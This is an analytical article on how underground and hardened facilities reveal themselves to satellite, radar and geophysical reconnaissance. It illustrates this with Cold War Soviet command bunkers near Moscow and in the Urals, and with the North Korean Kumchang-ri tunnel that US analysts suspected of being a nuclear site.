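# Underground and hardened facilities as concealment from overhead reconnaissance

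## How a buried facility shows itself to satellites and aircraft

An underground facility is a space for equipment or people built below ground or inside a mountain, together with its entrances and the surface buildings that support it. Governments use these facilities as command posts, missile bases, aircraft shelters, weapons plants and stores for fuel or grain. Richelson's *Underground Facilities* (2012), an essay that accompanies a collection of declassified US documents, describes two examples from before the satellite era. In August 1943 Germany decided to move production of the V-2 rocket underground near Nordhausen to escape Allied bombing. The British photo-interpreter Constance Babington-Smith found evidence in aerial photographs of a buried jet-fighter factory at Kahla.

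By 2005 the US Defense Intelligence Agency had identified about 10,000 hardened or buried sites in the territory of potential adversaries, according to the National Research Council's *Effects of Nuclear Earth-Penetrator and Other Weapons* (2005). About a fifth of them had a major strategic function, such as protecting leaders or storing nuclear weapons. The number of known strategic sites was growing by about 10 percent a year, mostly because analysts were discovering existing sites and partly because new ones were being built.

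### Protection against concealment

A buried site may survive an attack and may escape notice, but in practice these two benefits conflict. The Pentagon mentioned both benefits in 1996, when it reported that Libya was digging a chemical weapons plant into the hills near Tarhunah.

Protection became the stronger motive after the Gulf War of 1991, in which US aircraft destroyed many shallow bunkers. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Threats Go Deep*, Major General Gary Curtin, then director of the US Defense Special Weapons Agency, said that governments judged their old bunkers too weak and began to build into mountains. But much of what makes a site hard to destroy also makes it easier to find. A deeper hall needs longer tunnels, which produce more spoil, the rock and earth that crews dig out and dump outside. A command post that has to work under bombardment needs spare ventilation, power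 and communications, so more shafts and cables reach the surface. Fences and air defences also show that a hillside is worth guarding.

The National Research Council describes two sites, without naming the countries, that show how widely designs can differ. One is a reserve command post for nuclear forces in remote mountains, with two horizontal entrances, a vertical shaft and an overburden (the thickness of rock or earth above an underground hall) of 400 to 700 metres. The other is a bunker for making and storing biological weapons, with one entrance and 7 metres of compacted soil over its concrete roof. It sits inside a civilian research and production complex, with a large population within half a kilometre. A bomb could reach the bunker far more easily than the command post, but an image analyst would have much less reason to pick it out.

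A government can also hide the work at a site without hiding the site itself. North Korea's Musudan-ri launch site was already known when the country reportedly built an underground fuelling facility there, around the start of 2009, so that satellites would give less warning of a launch.

### Three ways of building

Cut-and-cover means building in an open pit and then burying the structure under earth and concrete. Crews normally build large underground facilities this way, according to NTI, a US non-profit that works on nuclear security, and Iran did so at Natanz. While the pit is open, a single good image shows the building's outline, floor area and internal walls, and shadows show how deep the floor is. Once crews fill the pit, the site looks like disturbed ground and later like a field, so much depends on whether a satellite passed over while the pit was open. The cover is usually thin.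 Many of these bunkers have the equivalent of less than 3 metres of concrete overhead, but one national command bunker lies under three layers of soil or crushed rock, each 3 metres thick, with a metre of concrete between them to set off bombs early.

Tunnelling into a mountainside exposes much less, because the hall is never open to the sky. The crew starts at a portal, the surface entrance of a tunnel, and works inward with explosives or a boring machine. Observers can see the portals, the access road, the workers' camp and the spoil, but they have to infer the rest. A terrain map helps a little. If the tunnel runs level from the portal, observers can subtract the portal's elevation from that of the ground above the hall to estimate the overburden, the thickness of rock over it. If the tunnel slopes, this estimate is wrong, and there may be no sign of the slope on the surface.

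A deep vertical shaft does not need a mountain. The crew puts a drilling rig or hoist tower over the hole and brings the rock up the shaft, which concentrates the evidence in one small area. A concrete slab can hide the finished opening, as it does at the reserve command post in the mountains. Shafts and tunnels often occur together. Open Nuclear Network's *Strengthening Nuclear Test Ban Monitoring and Verification* reports a new horizontal tunnel and vertical drilling at Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site, along with possible first excavations for another underground facility.

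Many buried command complexes and missile tunnels lie 100 to 400 metres underground, most of them at less than 250 metres. A few reach 500 or even 700 metres in strong granite or limestone.

### What has to cross the surface

A buried facility cannot operate sealed off from the surface. Workers bring out rock during construction, and afterwards people, air, power and much else keep moving in and out. Analysts use the term "signature" for an observable trace that lets them infer a hidden activity.

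The bulkiest sign of a buried facility is spoil, the rock dug out to make it. Rock takes up about 50% more space once broken, so a hall 100 metres long, 20 wide and 10 high produces about 30,000 cubic metres of spoil, or some 2,500 lorry loads. Analysts measure the heaps to estimate how much a crew has dug, as they have at Pickaxe Mountain, an Iranian tunnel complex near Natanz.

A buried facility needs roads, housing, parking and a guarded gate for its workers and supplies, and sometimes a railway spur. Vehicles come and go in a regular pattern, so analysts can tell a busy site from an abandoned one by comparing images of the same gate taken over time.

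An underground facility where people work needs air intakes and exhaust openings, often on a slope where nothing else would be built. These openings can reveal the facility to satellites and aircraft, and they are also weak points. The United States bombed a ventilation shaft at Fordow, an Iranian enrichment plant inside a mountain.

Electricity usually arrives by overhead line through a substation, and both are easy to photograph. Burying the cable leaves a trench scar and does not remove its magnetic field. *Characterization of Underground Facilities* (Happer, Cornwall and colleagues, 1999) describes airborne magnetic sensors that could detect power lines up to 40 kilometres away and as much as 100 metres below ground.

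Nearly all the electricity that machines use underground becomes heat, which the operator must remove with air or water. The signs of this are warm exhaust, cooling equipment and, in winter, bare patches in the snow. They grow with the power consumed, which makes heat the main difficulty in hiding a hall full of computers.

Water enters a buried facility through pipes and tanks and leaves through drains. Groundwater also collects in the tunnels, and pumps discharge it near a portal, where it can stain the slope or turn it green. Waste water may carry chemical traces of the work inside.

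A buried facility needs antennas or cable trenches to communicate, and anyone with a receiver can pick up its radio signals. Some builders have tried to hide the antennas. Richelson notes that in 1982 US analysts used satellite photographs to identify radio-relay masts in the Soviet Union and Poland that could apparently retract into concrete shafts.

### What the satellites measure

Optical satellites record reflected sunlight, and the width of their mirror limits the detail they can see. For light of wavelength λ, a mirror of diameter D at height h cannot distinguish points closer together than about 1.22λh/D. From 300 kilometres up, a 2.4-metre mirror, the size of Hubble's, can distinguish points about 8 centimetres apart. *A Boom With a View* (Jagula, 2022) gives a similar figure of perhaps 10 centimetres for the best US military satellites, and 25 centimetres as the US government's limit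 for images on commercial sale. Airbus sells images at 30 centimetres, fine enough to tell a lorry from a car. The European Union's free Sentinel-2 images have 10-metre pixels, which are too coarse to show a lorry but can show a new road or a patch of freshly bared soil.

A camera sharp enough to resolve a lorry photographs only a narrow strip, so somebody has to choose its target. With less detail, a pair of Sentinel-2 satellites covers the land every five days, and the American company Planet photographs nearly all of it daily at about 3 or 4 metres. Moric (2022), in *Capabilities of Commercial Satellite Earth Observation Systems and Applications for Nuclear Verification*, counted about 300 optical and radar systems with publicly available images at 5 metres or better, as of September 2021. With so many in orbit, a customer can have one place photographed repeatedly. Puccioni, in *Detection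 via Persistence*, describes a project by Sandia National Laboratories and the satellite company BlackSky to use such frequent images to follow a site's "pattern of life", its daily routine.

Frequent images do not tell an analyst which of a million hillsides to examine. That takes a cue, the first piece of information, often from a person or an intercept, that tells analysts where to look. China's Project 816 shows how much a cue can matter. Work began in 1966 on an underground plutonium reactor with 104,000 square metres of floor, about 20 football fields, and the project was 85 percent complete when the government abandoned it in 1982. Frank Pabian of Los Alamos National Laboratory worked out its location with public mapping and imagery tools in 2010, after China had revealed that it existed. (What US intelligence knew earlier is another matter.)

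Thermal-infrared satellites measure the radiation that the ground gives off, and hence the temperature of its surface. They cannot detect the heat of a hall deep inside a mountain through the rock, because heat takes roughly three years to travel 10 metres through rock and, since the time grows with the square of the distance, about three centuries to travel 100. They can detect a warm vent, but this depends almost entirely on pixel size. An opening 2 metres square that is 30 degrees warmer than its surroundings raises the average temperature of one of the US Landsat satellites' 100-metre thermal pixels by about a hundredth of a degree, which is lost in the noise. The same opening adds about 10 degrees to a 3.5-metre pixel, the size that the British company SatVu achieved with a short-lived satellite in 2023.

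Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) images the ground from aircraft or satellites, at night and through cloud. The radar sends out pulses and records how strongly the ground returns them. Flat desert appears dark in the image, while walls, buildings and graded roads appear bright. The radar also records the phase of the returning wave, so comparing two passes can measure small movements of the ground between them. For Europe's Sentinel-1 satellites, which each repeat their track every 12 days, one full cycle of phase corresponds to about 28 millimetres of movement towards or away from the satellite.

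Tunnels make the ground above them sink. Happer and colleagues cite a tunnel 4.25 metres wide, dug 13.4 metres down in clay at Willington Quay in England, where the surface had dropped 2.2 centimetres after 23 days and 8 centimetres after 504 days. Radar could easily measure that, but this tunnel was shallow and in soft ground, so it is little guide to a hall under 100 metres of granite. Happer and colleagues also proposed a way to make tunnel mouths stand out in radar images, by searching for echoes that arrive late because the pulse has travelled down the tunnel and back. They had tested the method in a computer simulation but had yet to test it on real radar data.

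Change detection, comparing images of one place over time to find what has been built, moved or used, has proved more useful than any single image. It needs a picture from before the digging started, which is why Happer and colleagues urged the Pentagon to collect images of suspect areas as early as possible. Public archives now do much of this collection automatically. Analysts at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compared six years of archived Sentinel-1 radar data and Sentinel-2 optical images of Pickaxe Mountain for *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity* (2026). Where the radar return grew stronger and the optical images showed less bare soil, they inferred that hard surfaces and traffic had replaced fresh digging. They then bought sharper images to check.

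### Why geophysical sensors have to come close

The sensors described so far record the surface, whereas vibration, magnetism and gravity carry information from below it. In the late 1990s the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, asked JASON, a group of independent scientists who advise the US government, whether measuring them could reveal buried facilities. In their 1999 study, Happer and colleagues concluded that sensing from a distance was feasible but mostly difficult, and that small sensors that someone places near the site were more promising. The physical reasons differ from method to method.

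| Method | What it responds to | Useful distance | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geophones (ground microphones) | Digging, pumps, generators, fans | About 200–600 m in rock, 20–60 m in soil, at the highest useful frequencies | The ground absorbs the vibration |
| Passive magnetic sensing | Motors and generators | About 1 km | Steep loss with distance; natural magnetic noise |
| Gravity gradiometry | The missing mass of a cavity | About 100 m | Weak signal |
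| Low-frequency electromagnetic mapping | A cavity's different electrical resistance | Directly overhead, with readings every few metres | Groundwater; simple countermeasures |

Vibration from machinery can reveal a buried facility. If a machine feeds one watt of acoustic power into the ground, the surface 100 metres away moves at about 2.5 micrometres per second, before any absorption. A geophone can detect much weaker motion than that. But the ground absorbs high frequencies fastest, and an analyst needs those to locate a machine to within a few tens of metres. Locating it also takes at least three sensors, preferably spread around the source, which in a hostile country means putting them on top of the facility.

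A laser might detect a buried facility's vibrations without anyone visiting the site to place sensors. It measures the vibration of a distant surface from the shift in frequency of the reflected light. The contractor Litton had used one to detect a tunnel-boring machine working 50 metres down, and thought the method could work from drones and even from orbit. Happer and colleagues were impressed by the tests but cautious about the ground as a target. The boring machine ran at a megawatt, and fans and lifts are far quieter. Turbulent air also raised the laser's noise power to between a thousand and a million times that of a geophone, so they judged the conventional technique impractical on bare ground beyond a fraction of a kilometre. Their summary table nonetheless lists lasers on aircraft and satellites as promising. The most likely explanation is that they had in mind targets such as an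 exhaust stack connected to a generator, which shakes much harder than soil, though a carefully hidden site may not have an exposed stack.

Distance limits magnetic detection far more than rock does, because the slowly varying fields of electrical machinery pass through soil with little loss. The field of a simple magnetic source falls with the cube of the distance, so the field of a machine that is just detectable at 1 kilometre is 27 million times weaker at 300 kilometres. Magnetic noise from lightning and disturbances in the upper atmosphere would mask it long before that distance.

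Gravity measurements work no better from orbit. Happer and colleagues calculated that an instrument of the time could detect a long tunnel if its depth plus the aircraft's height was no more than 29 times the tunnel's radius. An aircraft that could reach the site could therefore detect a tunnel of 5 metres' radius, 45 metres down, from 100 metres up. By the same rule, a satellite at 300 kilometres could detect only tunnels with a radius of at least 10 kilometres. Because the signal is proportional to the square of the radius, a satellite instrument 10,000 times more sensitive would still need a tunnel with a radius of 100 metres.

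Electromagnetic mapping had some successes in the study. In Alaska, one contractor located an abandoned mine tunnel 2.5 metres wide and 25 metres down, though the rock was uniform and the contractor already knew the tunnel was there. The detectors took readings every 4 metres along the surface. Happer and colleagues thought it prohibitive to cover a whole suspect area that way, and pointed out that a layer of chicken wire on or just under the soil would prevent imaging.

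The shimmer of warm air above a vent is easier to see from the ground than from overhead. A person looking sideways through simple optics from a few kilometres away can see distant scenery wobble behind the exhaust. From overhead, the background is only a few metres behind the warm air, so the bending of the light doesn't shift it visibly.

The search for North Korea's infiltration tunnels under the demilitarised zone tested these methods with unusually good access. From 1974, hundreds of South Korean and US personnel looked for the tunnels with aerial photographs, drilling rigs, seismic listening and sensors lowered into boreholes. They found four in 16 years, while defectors indicated that about a dozen had been complete by the 1970s. The North Koreans masked the blasting with artillery practice. Defectors were also the most important source for the tunnels the searchers found, and the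 geophysical instruments mainly narrowed down locations that people had already supplied.

The 1999 judgements still fit public practice. CSIS's 2026 work uses the radar change detection that Happer and colleagues favoured, and includes no seismic, magnetic or gravity measurements of the mountain. Secret work may be more advanced. In 1997 the US government set up a joint Underground Facility Analysis Center, whose staff grew from 20 to 240 by 2009. The center draws on the Air Force's seismic specialists and the US Geological Survey. Better instruments and signal processing can extend the distances in the table, but satellites orbit hundreds of kilometres up.

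### Existence, purpose, contents

Analysts studying a suspected buried site need to know whether a facility exists there, what it is for, what is inside and how deep it lies. These questions get harder to answer from above in roughly that order. Richelson divides the work of US intelligence on buried sites along much the same lines, and adds a further list of depth, geology and hardening for sites that planners may want to bomb.

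Overhead images are best at showing that an underground facility exists. A portal with a spoil heap beside it leaves little doubt that someone has dug a tunnel. The absence of a visible portal is weaker evidence that there is no tunnel, because the builders may have finished before anyone looked, or the entrance may be inside a shed or a basement.

Analysts usually need comparisons with known sites, or information from human sources and intercepts, to work out what a buried facility is for. NTI gives the example of a suspect factory in Myanmar that looked exactly like others built by the country's Directorate of Defense Industries. Satellite images also helped to show that the Matiran site in Iran was unlikely to be a secret centrifuge plant. At Lop Nur, analysts could identify the new tunnel and the drilling, but Open Nuclear Network still found the exact purpose unclear.

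Images offer only indirect evidence of what a buried facility contains. The press reported in June 1996 that Libya had stopped work at Tarhunah, but observers could establish only that nothing was happening outside. CSIS, with six years of data on Pickaxe Mountain, could neither confirm nor refute an Israeli claim that Iran had moved centrifuges into it. Mistakes about what is inside a facility can kill people. The Amiriyah bunker in Baghdad was a known structure, built as an air-raid shelter and later converted into a military command centre, and senior Iraqi officers were using it for communications in 1991. The United States did not know that civilians slept on the top floor at night, and killed a number of them when it bombed the bunker on 13 February.

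## Soviet command bunkers near Moscow and in the Urals

From the 1950s the Soviet Union built underground command posts from which its leaders could run the country during a nuclear war. The most important were beneath Moscow and in the countryside to the south. In the late 1970s the Soviet Union also began tunnelling under Yamantau, a mountain in the southern Urals about 1,300 kilometres east of the capital, and started another command post at Kosvinsky, farther north in the same range. American satellites photographed these sites for decades. Analysts could see where crews were digging, but they had to rely on human sources or guesswork to determine the depth, the layout and sometimes even the purpose.

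### From photographs to a list of bunkers

By 1966, US analysts had found several hardened command facilities around Moscow in reconnaissance photographs. The National Photographic Interpretation Center described them that year in *Hardened Central Command Facilities Moskva Area, USSR*. The analysts thought some probably belonged to the Strategic Rocket Forces, which ran the Soviet land-based missiles, but could not tell which command the rest served.

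The CIA's *Soviet Civil Defense Alternate Headquarters/Command Facilities* used imagery and "collateral" (information from other sources, such as agents) to identify 13 reserve command posts for civil defence.

The fullest declassified account is the CIA's *Soviet Wartime Management* (1983), a top-secret memorandum that the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) drafted with the CIA and several other agencies. It relied heavily on people who had served in the Soviet system and could describe things that satellites could not photograph. One described working on two shelters under a Moscow apartment block for senior party officials. Other sources corroborated only that senior officials lived in the building.

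The analysts estimated that the Soviet leadership needed between 821 and 1,642 wartime relocation sites outside the cities. They based the estimate on a list of the organisations that would have to keep working in a nuclear war, from the top command down to 148 regional governments, allowing one site for each in the lower figure and two in the higher. They believed that at least 821 sites existed, but had located only a small percentage.

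The analysts' cost estimate had a similar weakness. They extrapolated from 115 facilities to a national total of 8 to 16 billion roubles, or $28 billion to $56 billion at 1981 American prices. For bunkers, they assumed the equipment inside cost at least as much as the structure. An émigré who had helped plan one type of site remembered a preliminary budget of 5 million roubles, more than twice the 2.3 million the analysts had calculated for an identical site.

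### Sharapovo and Chekhov

The analysts put three complexes in their top category: Sharapovo and Chekhov, both south of Moscow, and Chaadayevka, about 630 kilometres from the capital. Such complexes had several bunkers and large surface support areas, and some had a railway spur and helicopter pads, so they were not hard to notice. The Soviet Union built Sharapovo and Chekhov in the late 1950s and had been expanding them since the early 1970s. According to the CIA memorandum, Sharapovo was "probably" for the Defense Council, the top political and military body in wartime, and Chekhov was for the General Staff.

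By 1983 American analysts had concluded that both sites were harder, deeper and much less vulnerable than they had estimated earlier. A note to the cost figures suggests a depth of about 100 metres for Sharapovo. For more than a decade, the Soviet Union had concealed how much work it was doing there. *The Mineshaft Gap*, Jeffrey Lewis's essay for NTI, cites an April 1971 photo-interpretation report for Sharapovo, so the analysts had probably known of the site for at least 12 years when they revised its depth.

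The declassified text does not explain what prompted the revision. Earlier analysts may have pictured a shallower, domed structure, but this is a guess based only on a drawing caption that mentions the "reassessment" of "dome-shaped" bunkers.

The cost estimates depended on what was visible from above. The analysts put Chaadayevka at 72 million roubles and Sharapovo at 48 million, partly because Chaadayevka had a large recreation area, including a theatre worth nearly $4 million. They warned that the Sharapovo figure would be much too low if the bunkers were as deep and extensive as the new assessment indicated.

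The location of another bunker in the area, at Voronovo, is uncertain in public sources. In early 1997 the CIA reported that Russia had nearly finished a leaders' bunker there, about 45 miles (72 kilometres) south of Moscow. In *Voronovo*, the research group GlobalSecurity.org gives coordinates for the site but warns that many places around Moscow have the same name. The coordinates are about 54 kilometres from the Kremlin, so the group may have identified the wrong village, or the reported distance may be wrong.

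### Ramenki and the reported metro lines

*Soviet Military Power* was a report on Soviet forces that the Pentagon published almost every year in the 1980s. The 1988 edition came with the first extensive public discussion of the leadership bunkers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Underground Shelters Built for Soviet Leaders*. In the Pentagon's account, officials could go from their offices through concealed entrances down to shelters, some of them hundreds of metres below the city. They could survive there for months, or take a secret underground line to Vnukovo airfield, 17 miles (27 kilometres) south-west of Moscow.

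The Pentagon also printed an annotated satellite photograph of a relocation site. According to Richelson, it showed an entrance, a surface support area and a place to transfer between road and rail. To show the inside, the Pentagon used an artist's drawing, which it reprinted in 1991.

In 1988 Frank Carlucci, the US defence secretary, said that the shelters could have "only one purpose", to let Soviet leaders fight a protracted nuclear war. Photographs of the entrances cannot establish that, because a government that feared an attack and wanted its leaders to survive would dig much the same tunnels. Nine years later the Pentagon took roughly that view. Kozaryn, in *Russians Still Digging Bunkers* (1997), reports that its spokesman, Kenneth Bacon, called the continuing work defensive and pointed out that money spent on tunnels could not go into missiles.

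The best-known of the Moscow bunkers is Ramenki, about 6 miles (10 kilometres) from the city centre and close to Moscow State University. The most detailed claims about it come from one KGB officer, whose account to a Soviet newspaper Time reported in *Moscow's Secret Plans*. The officer, who said he had helped build the bunker, described an underground city of about 500 acres, with levels 70 to 120 metres below ground. He said it could hold 120,000 people, with food for up to 30 years, and dated the work from the second half of the 1960s to the mid-1970s. Time offered no photograph or measurement in support.

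The size is hard to believe if he meant floor space. Five hundred acres is about 2 million square metres, nearly 20 times the floor area of Project 816, the abandoned Chinese reactor complex that Richelson calls the world's largest "man-made cave". He may have meant the whole area the tunnels spread across, most of which could be solid rock.

The American figure is much lower, at 10,000 people, but its origin is unclear. Lewis gives it as the capacity of two bunkers under Moscow and attributes it to a leaked DIA report, but his notes refer to a 1991 Pentagon report. The blog Andrew the Prophet (2017), which reposted a summary of a Times of London article, attributes the figure to a new DIA report and adds a depth of 985 feet (300 metres). Lewis and the blog both quote the phrase "enormous underground leadership bunker adjacent to Moscow State University". Richelson traces it to the 1991 report,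 in which the Pentagon repeated a story from the Soviet press. At least part of what newspapers presented in 2017 as an intelligence finding therefore came from the Soviet press, and possibly from the same KGB officer. The DIA may have had better evidence that it chose not to publish.

Time also describes an ordinary shelter 40 feet (12 metres) below the university's main building, where water had flooded some rooms and thieves had taken more than half of the wooden beds. People who talk about a bunker at the university may not all mean the same one.

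The special metro lines, popularly known as Metro-2, are still known only from reports. A former employee of the Moscow metro told American intelligence about closed installations for the leadership that trains could enter from the regular lines. The CIA's 1983 memorandum accepts that such installations existed and notes that the metro's own administration was responsible for building them. It says only that sources had reported long-distance tunnels from central Moscow to Chekhov and Sharapovo, to the air defence headquarters at Chernoye, and to Vnukovo.

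Five years later, the Pentagon told the public about the Vnukovo line without that caution, at least as the Los Angeles Times reported it. New evidence may have justified the change, but the newspaper's account contains none.

Satellites could do little to establish whether secret tunnels were being dug under Moscow. The city was extending its public metro throughout these years, so shafts, ventilation kiosks and lorries full of rock were normal sights, and those from a secret tunnel would have been hard to tell apart from the rest.

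### Kosvinsky

Russia kept building underground facilities after the Soviet Union collapsed. In April 1997 the Washington Times published parts of a top-secret CIA report on the construction, which, according to the report as quoted in GlobalSecurity.org's digest *News and Views*, "appears larger than previously assessed". One project was a command post at Kosvinsky that could survive a nuclear attack. The press compared it with Cheyenne Mountain, the American air defence command's bunker in Colorado. The War Zone's *Putin Reveals Existence Of New Nuclear Command Bunker* dates its official completion to 1996.

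Published accounts usually place the Kosvinsky bunker under about 300 metres of granite, which would make it deeper than most buried command posts. An observer could estimate this depth from the portal's position and a terrain map. Some US analysts believe that Kosvinsky houses the command post for Perimeter, a Soviet system for ordering nuclear retaliation if an attack killed the leadership. No public image supports this belief, which concerns equipment inside the bunker.

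In 1997 the United States introduced the B61-11, a nuclear bomb designed to penetrate the ground before it explodes. Many people saw it as a direct response to Kosvinsky, as The War Zone notes, and the dates fit. But US officials had already acknowledged in 1987 that work was under way on a new family of earth-penetrating nuclear warheads, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Building Bunkers in Key Cities*.

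Analysts broadly agree about what Kosvinsky is for, but no pictures of its interior are public. When Lewis and his colleagues built a roughly to-scale model of it in the computer game Minecraft, they had to imagine much of the inside, based on photographs of American and other Soviet bunkers.

### Yamantau

Yamantau is the clearest case of a site that the United States watched for years without learning its purpose. Lewis dates the start of construction to 1978. On 16 April 1996, after a New York Times article about the mountain, US officials said they had been observing it for more than ten years. They also said that successive administrations had asked Moscow what it was for and never got an answer, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *No Answers on Russian Urals Complex*. A railway, a highway and thousands of workers served the site. American specialists' guesses ranged from a nuclear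 command post to a secret production plant.

Images could not show which of these guesses was right, probably because the site was still under construction. Crews need much the same roads, railways and housing whatever they are digging. The traces that distinguish a factory from a command post or a storage site appear only once the facility starts to operate, so a site that stays under construction for 20 years may never produce them.

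According to Wikipedia's *Mount Yamantau*, Russian officials at different times described the complex at Yamantau as a mine, a repository for treasures, a food store and a bunker for leaders in case of nuclear war. In 1996 the Defence Ministry said that it did not inform foreign media about facilities under construction to strengthen Russia's security. This statement sounds like an admission that Yamantau was military, but it was general enough to cover any site.

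On 17 April 1996 a senior officer of the missile forces also denied that his service was building, extending or modernising any site in the Urals, according to the Jamestown Foundation. Another part of the government could still have been doing the work. His denial covered Kosvinsky too, where American intelligence reported continuing construction a year later. GlobalSecurity.org's *Weapons of Mass Destruction (WMD)* summarises a separate Interfax report in which the commander of the missile forces went further and denied that anyone was building a nuclear bunker near Yamantau.

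Washington's interest in the bunkers was partly financial, because the United States was paying to dismantle Russian nuclear weapons. Before Congress would approve the aid, the White House had to certify that Russia was not starting military projects beyond its needs. US officials believed that Yamantau was connected with defence but said that it broke no arms treaty, so they saw no grounds to stop the payments. But in 1997 unnamed defence officials asked how Russia could say it lacked the money to meet its disarmament deadlines while it paid for bunkers, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *U.S. Government Puzzled but Not Worried about Russian Bunkers*. In the same year Congress accused Russia of a "deception and denial policy" about the mountain.

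Bacon said in 1997 that the Pentagon did not understand why Russia kept digging but did not feel threatened by it. He also described Russian bunkers in general as protection for leaders. But in an interview published in March 1998, General Eugene Habiger, then commander of US nuclear forces, estimated that Yamantau had "millions of square feet" of underground space and said, "We don't have a clue as to what they're doing there."

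Two million square feet would be about 186,000 square metres, nearly 80 percent more than the floor area of Project 816. Habiger did not explain the estimate in the passage Lewis quotes. American analysts most likely got it by measuring the excavated rock, from which they could have learned very little about what was put inside the mountain.

Lewis wrote during Donald Trump's first term that the site appeared abandoned. He cites only Habiger's interview there, which was already about two decades old, so readers cannot check what he based this on. If he is right, the Soviet Union and Russia spent many years on a complex that they may never have used, and the evidence that would have settled the argument may not exist. But a lack of visible activity on the surface is weak evidence that the underground complex is empty, and Russia has published no account that would resolve the question.

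### What the secrecy protected

The large complexes were only partly secret. American photo-interpreters had found several around Moscow by 1966, and the Pentagon's 1988 report described the network publicly. The Russian government has since become more open about them, and President Vladimir Putin has disclosed a newer nuclear command bunker. Russia kept the underground command facilities after the Soviet collapse, and the DIA's director told Congress in 2011 and 2012 that it was upgrading them.

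Lewis argues that secrecy about bunkers, in both Russia and the United States, is aimed at the domestic public, since foreign governments already know the locations. His best evidence is the bunker for Congress under the Greenbrier resort, which public pressure forced the government to close soon after the Washington Post revealed it in 1992. His argument explains why governments hide a bunker's existence, but it explains less convincingly why they hide its depth and layout, which an enemy needs to know to plan an attack. By hiding the extent of its work at Sharapovo and Chekhov, the Soviet Union led American planners to underestimate how hard the two sites would be to destroy.

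Smaller sites depended much more on concealment. According to the CIA memorandum, most Soviet leadership facilities would be vulnerable if American forces could locate them. A typical bunker had a flat concrete roof under at least 1 to 2 metres of soil. Its builders could cover it with a formal garden, vehicle park, sports field or building.

Many of these sites also had an ordinary peacetime use. Ministries put their relocation centres at rest homes, sanatoriums and children's holiday camps, which had water, roads and beds and stood in wooded countryside. In Ukraine, officials adopted a standard design for rural secondary schools with a command post underneath. Crews mostly dug separate bunkers in the late 1960s and early 1970s, more often put buildings on top in the mid-1970s, and favoured hardened basements from the late 1970s. The memorandum does not explain the change, which may have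 been made to save money, but each step left less for a satellite to photograph.

The analysts found one clue in Soviet publications, which from the early 1960s stopped mentioning holiday sites that belonged to individual ministries. Several of these sites turned out to be relocation centres. The clue did not narrow the search very much, because the analysts counted about 56,000 rest, recreation and health facilities in the country. Even if all 821 relocation sites in their minimum estimate had been at such facilities, only about one facility in 68 would have had a relocation site.

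## Kumchang-ri, a North Korean tunnel mistaken for a nuclear site

In the 1990s American satellites photographed a large tunnelling project near Kumchang-ri (also spelled Kumchang-ni or Geumchang-ri), a village in the hills of north-western North Korea. As at Yamantau, the photographs showed extensive digging but little about its purpose. This time US analysts came to believe that the mountain would house a nuclear reactor or a plant for extracting plutonium. American inspectors went inside in 1999 and found empty tunnels.

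### The judgement and the leak

The suspicion mattered because of the Agreed Framework, a 1994 deal under which North Korea froze plutonium production at Yongbyon, its main nuclear centre, in return for fuel oil and two civilian power reactors. Starting another graphite-moderated reactor, the type it had built at Yongbyon, would have broken the deal.

Satellite photographs had shown pipelines and tunnels under construction at Kumchang-ri in 1989, according to NTI's *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility*. North Korea cannot have started the tunnels to evade the deal, which came five years later, although it could have repurposed them later. Suspicion deepened when analysts established that the military construction crew that built Yongbyon was also working at Kumchang-ri.

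The New York Times disclosed the site on 17 August 1998. The Nautilus Institute's *NAPSNet Daily Report 17 August, 1998* (1998) summarises the article, in which unnamed officials described thousands of workers burrowing into a mountainside. In classified briefings, the Clinton administration had told members of Congress and the South Korean government that North Korea intended to build a reactor and a reprocessing plant (which separates plutonium from used reactor fuel) under the mountain. Estimates of the time needed to finish ranged from two to six years. The officials said they had intelligence besides photographs but would not describe it.

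A wire report in the Los Angeles Times, *15,000 North Koreans Working on Nuclear Project, Analysts Say*, put the workforce at 15,000. Both articles placed the site about 25 miles (40 kilometres) north-east of Yongbyon. Judging by the coordinates on the Federation of American Scientists' page *Kumchangni*, it is actually about 60 kilometres to the north-west.

The evidence for a nuclear site was weaker than the headlines suggested. One official told the New York Times that there was no evidence of anyone pouring cement for a reactor or a reprocessing plant. A week later the trade journal NuclearFuel, summarised in the Nautilus Institute's *NAPSNet Daily Report 24 August, 1998* (1998), reported that US agencies had no hard information linking the digging to any specific nuclear facility. One of its sources said that DIA experts were leaning towards an industrial or military purpose unconnected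 with the nuclear programme. Others have since blamed the DIA's forceful briefings for the alarm, so the agency may have been divided.

### What each trace showed

Analysts and politicians cited several signatures as evidence of a nuclear plant. Each one had an ordinary explanation as well.

| Observation | What it established | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Large heaps of spoil | Crews had dug out a great deal of rock | Any large underground facility |
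| The crew that built Yongbyon | The army had assigned an experienced unit | Another big military project |
| Dams and a pipeline | Somebody planned to store and move water | Hydroelectric power, industry, farming |
| Electric wiring | The site needed power | Drilling, lighting, ventilation |
| Electrified wire and many troops | The government wanted to keep people out | Any secret military site |

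The crew's history was the most specific of these clues, but it concerned the builders rather than the site. NTI notes that the dams and pipeline fitted a reactor's cooling system, but they would fit many other uses equally well.

South Korean claims went furthest. According to reports collected by FAS, the excavation measured 400,000 cubic metres and could hold a 200-megawatt-class graphite reactor. In October 1998 Kim Deog-ryong, an opposition member of parliament, predicted that plants at Kumchang-ri and nearby Taechon would start up in 2002 or 2003 and eventually produce enough plutonium for eight to ten weapons a year. He said the elite engineers, the wiring and the dam proved the sites were nuclear.

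An excavation of 400,000 cubic metres would produce about 600,000 cubic metres of broken rock, or some 50,000 lorry loads. The excavated space would certainly be large enough for a plutonium plant. The Congressional Research Service (2001) describes the reprocessing building at Yongbyon as about 600 feet (180 metres) long and several storeys high. A hall of that length, 30 metres wide and 20 metres high, would take up about 108,000 cubic metres, little more than a quarter of the South Korean figure. But the space could also hold an arms factory or a very large storage depot.

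### Nine months of bargaining

American and North Korean officials first discussed access in Pyongyang in November 1998. They talked for 12 hours without agreeing on terms, the Los Angeles Times reported in *N. Korea Bars U.S. Access to Suspected Nuclear Site*. North Korea initially said the tunnels were for storing food, and in December it asked for $300 million to let Americans see them. By March its officials said the site had a national security purpose, according to the Arms Control Association, a Washington research group. North Korea still denied that the site was nuclear.

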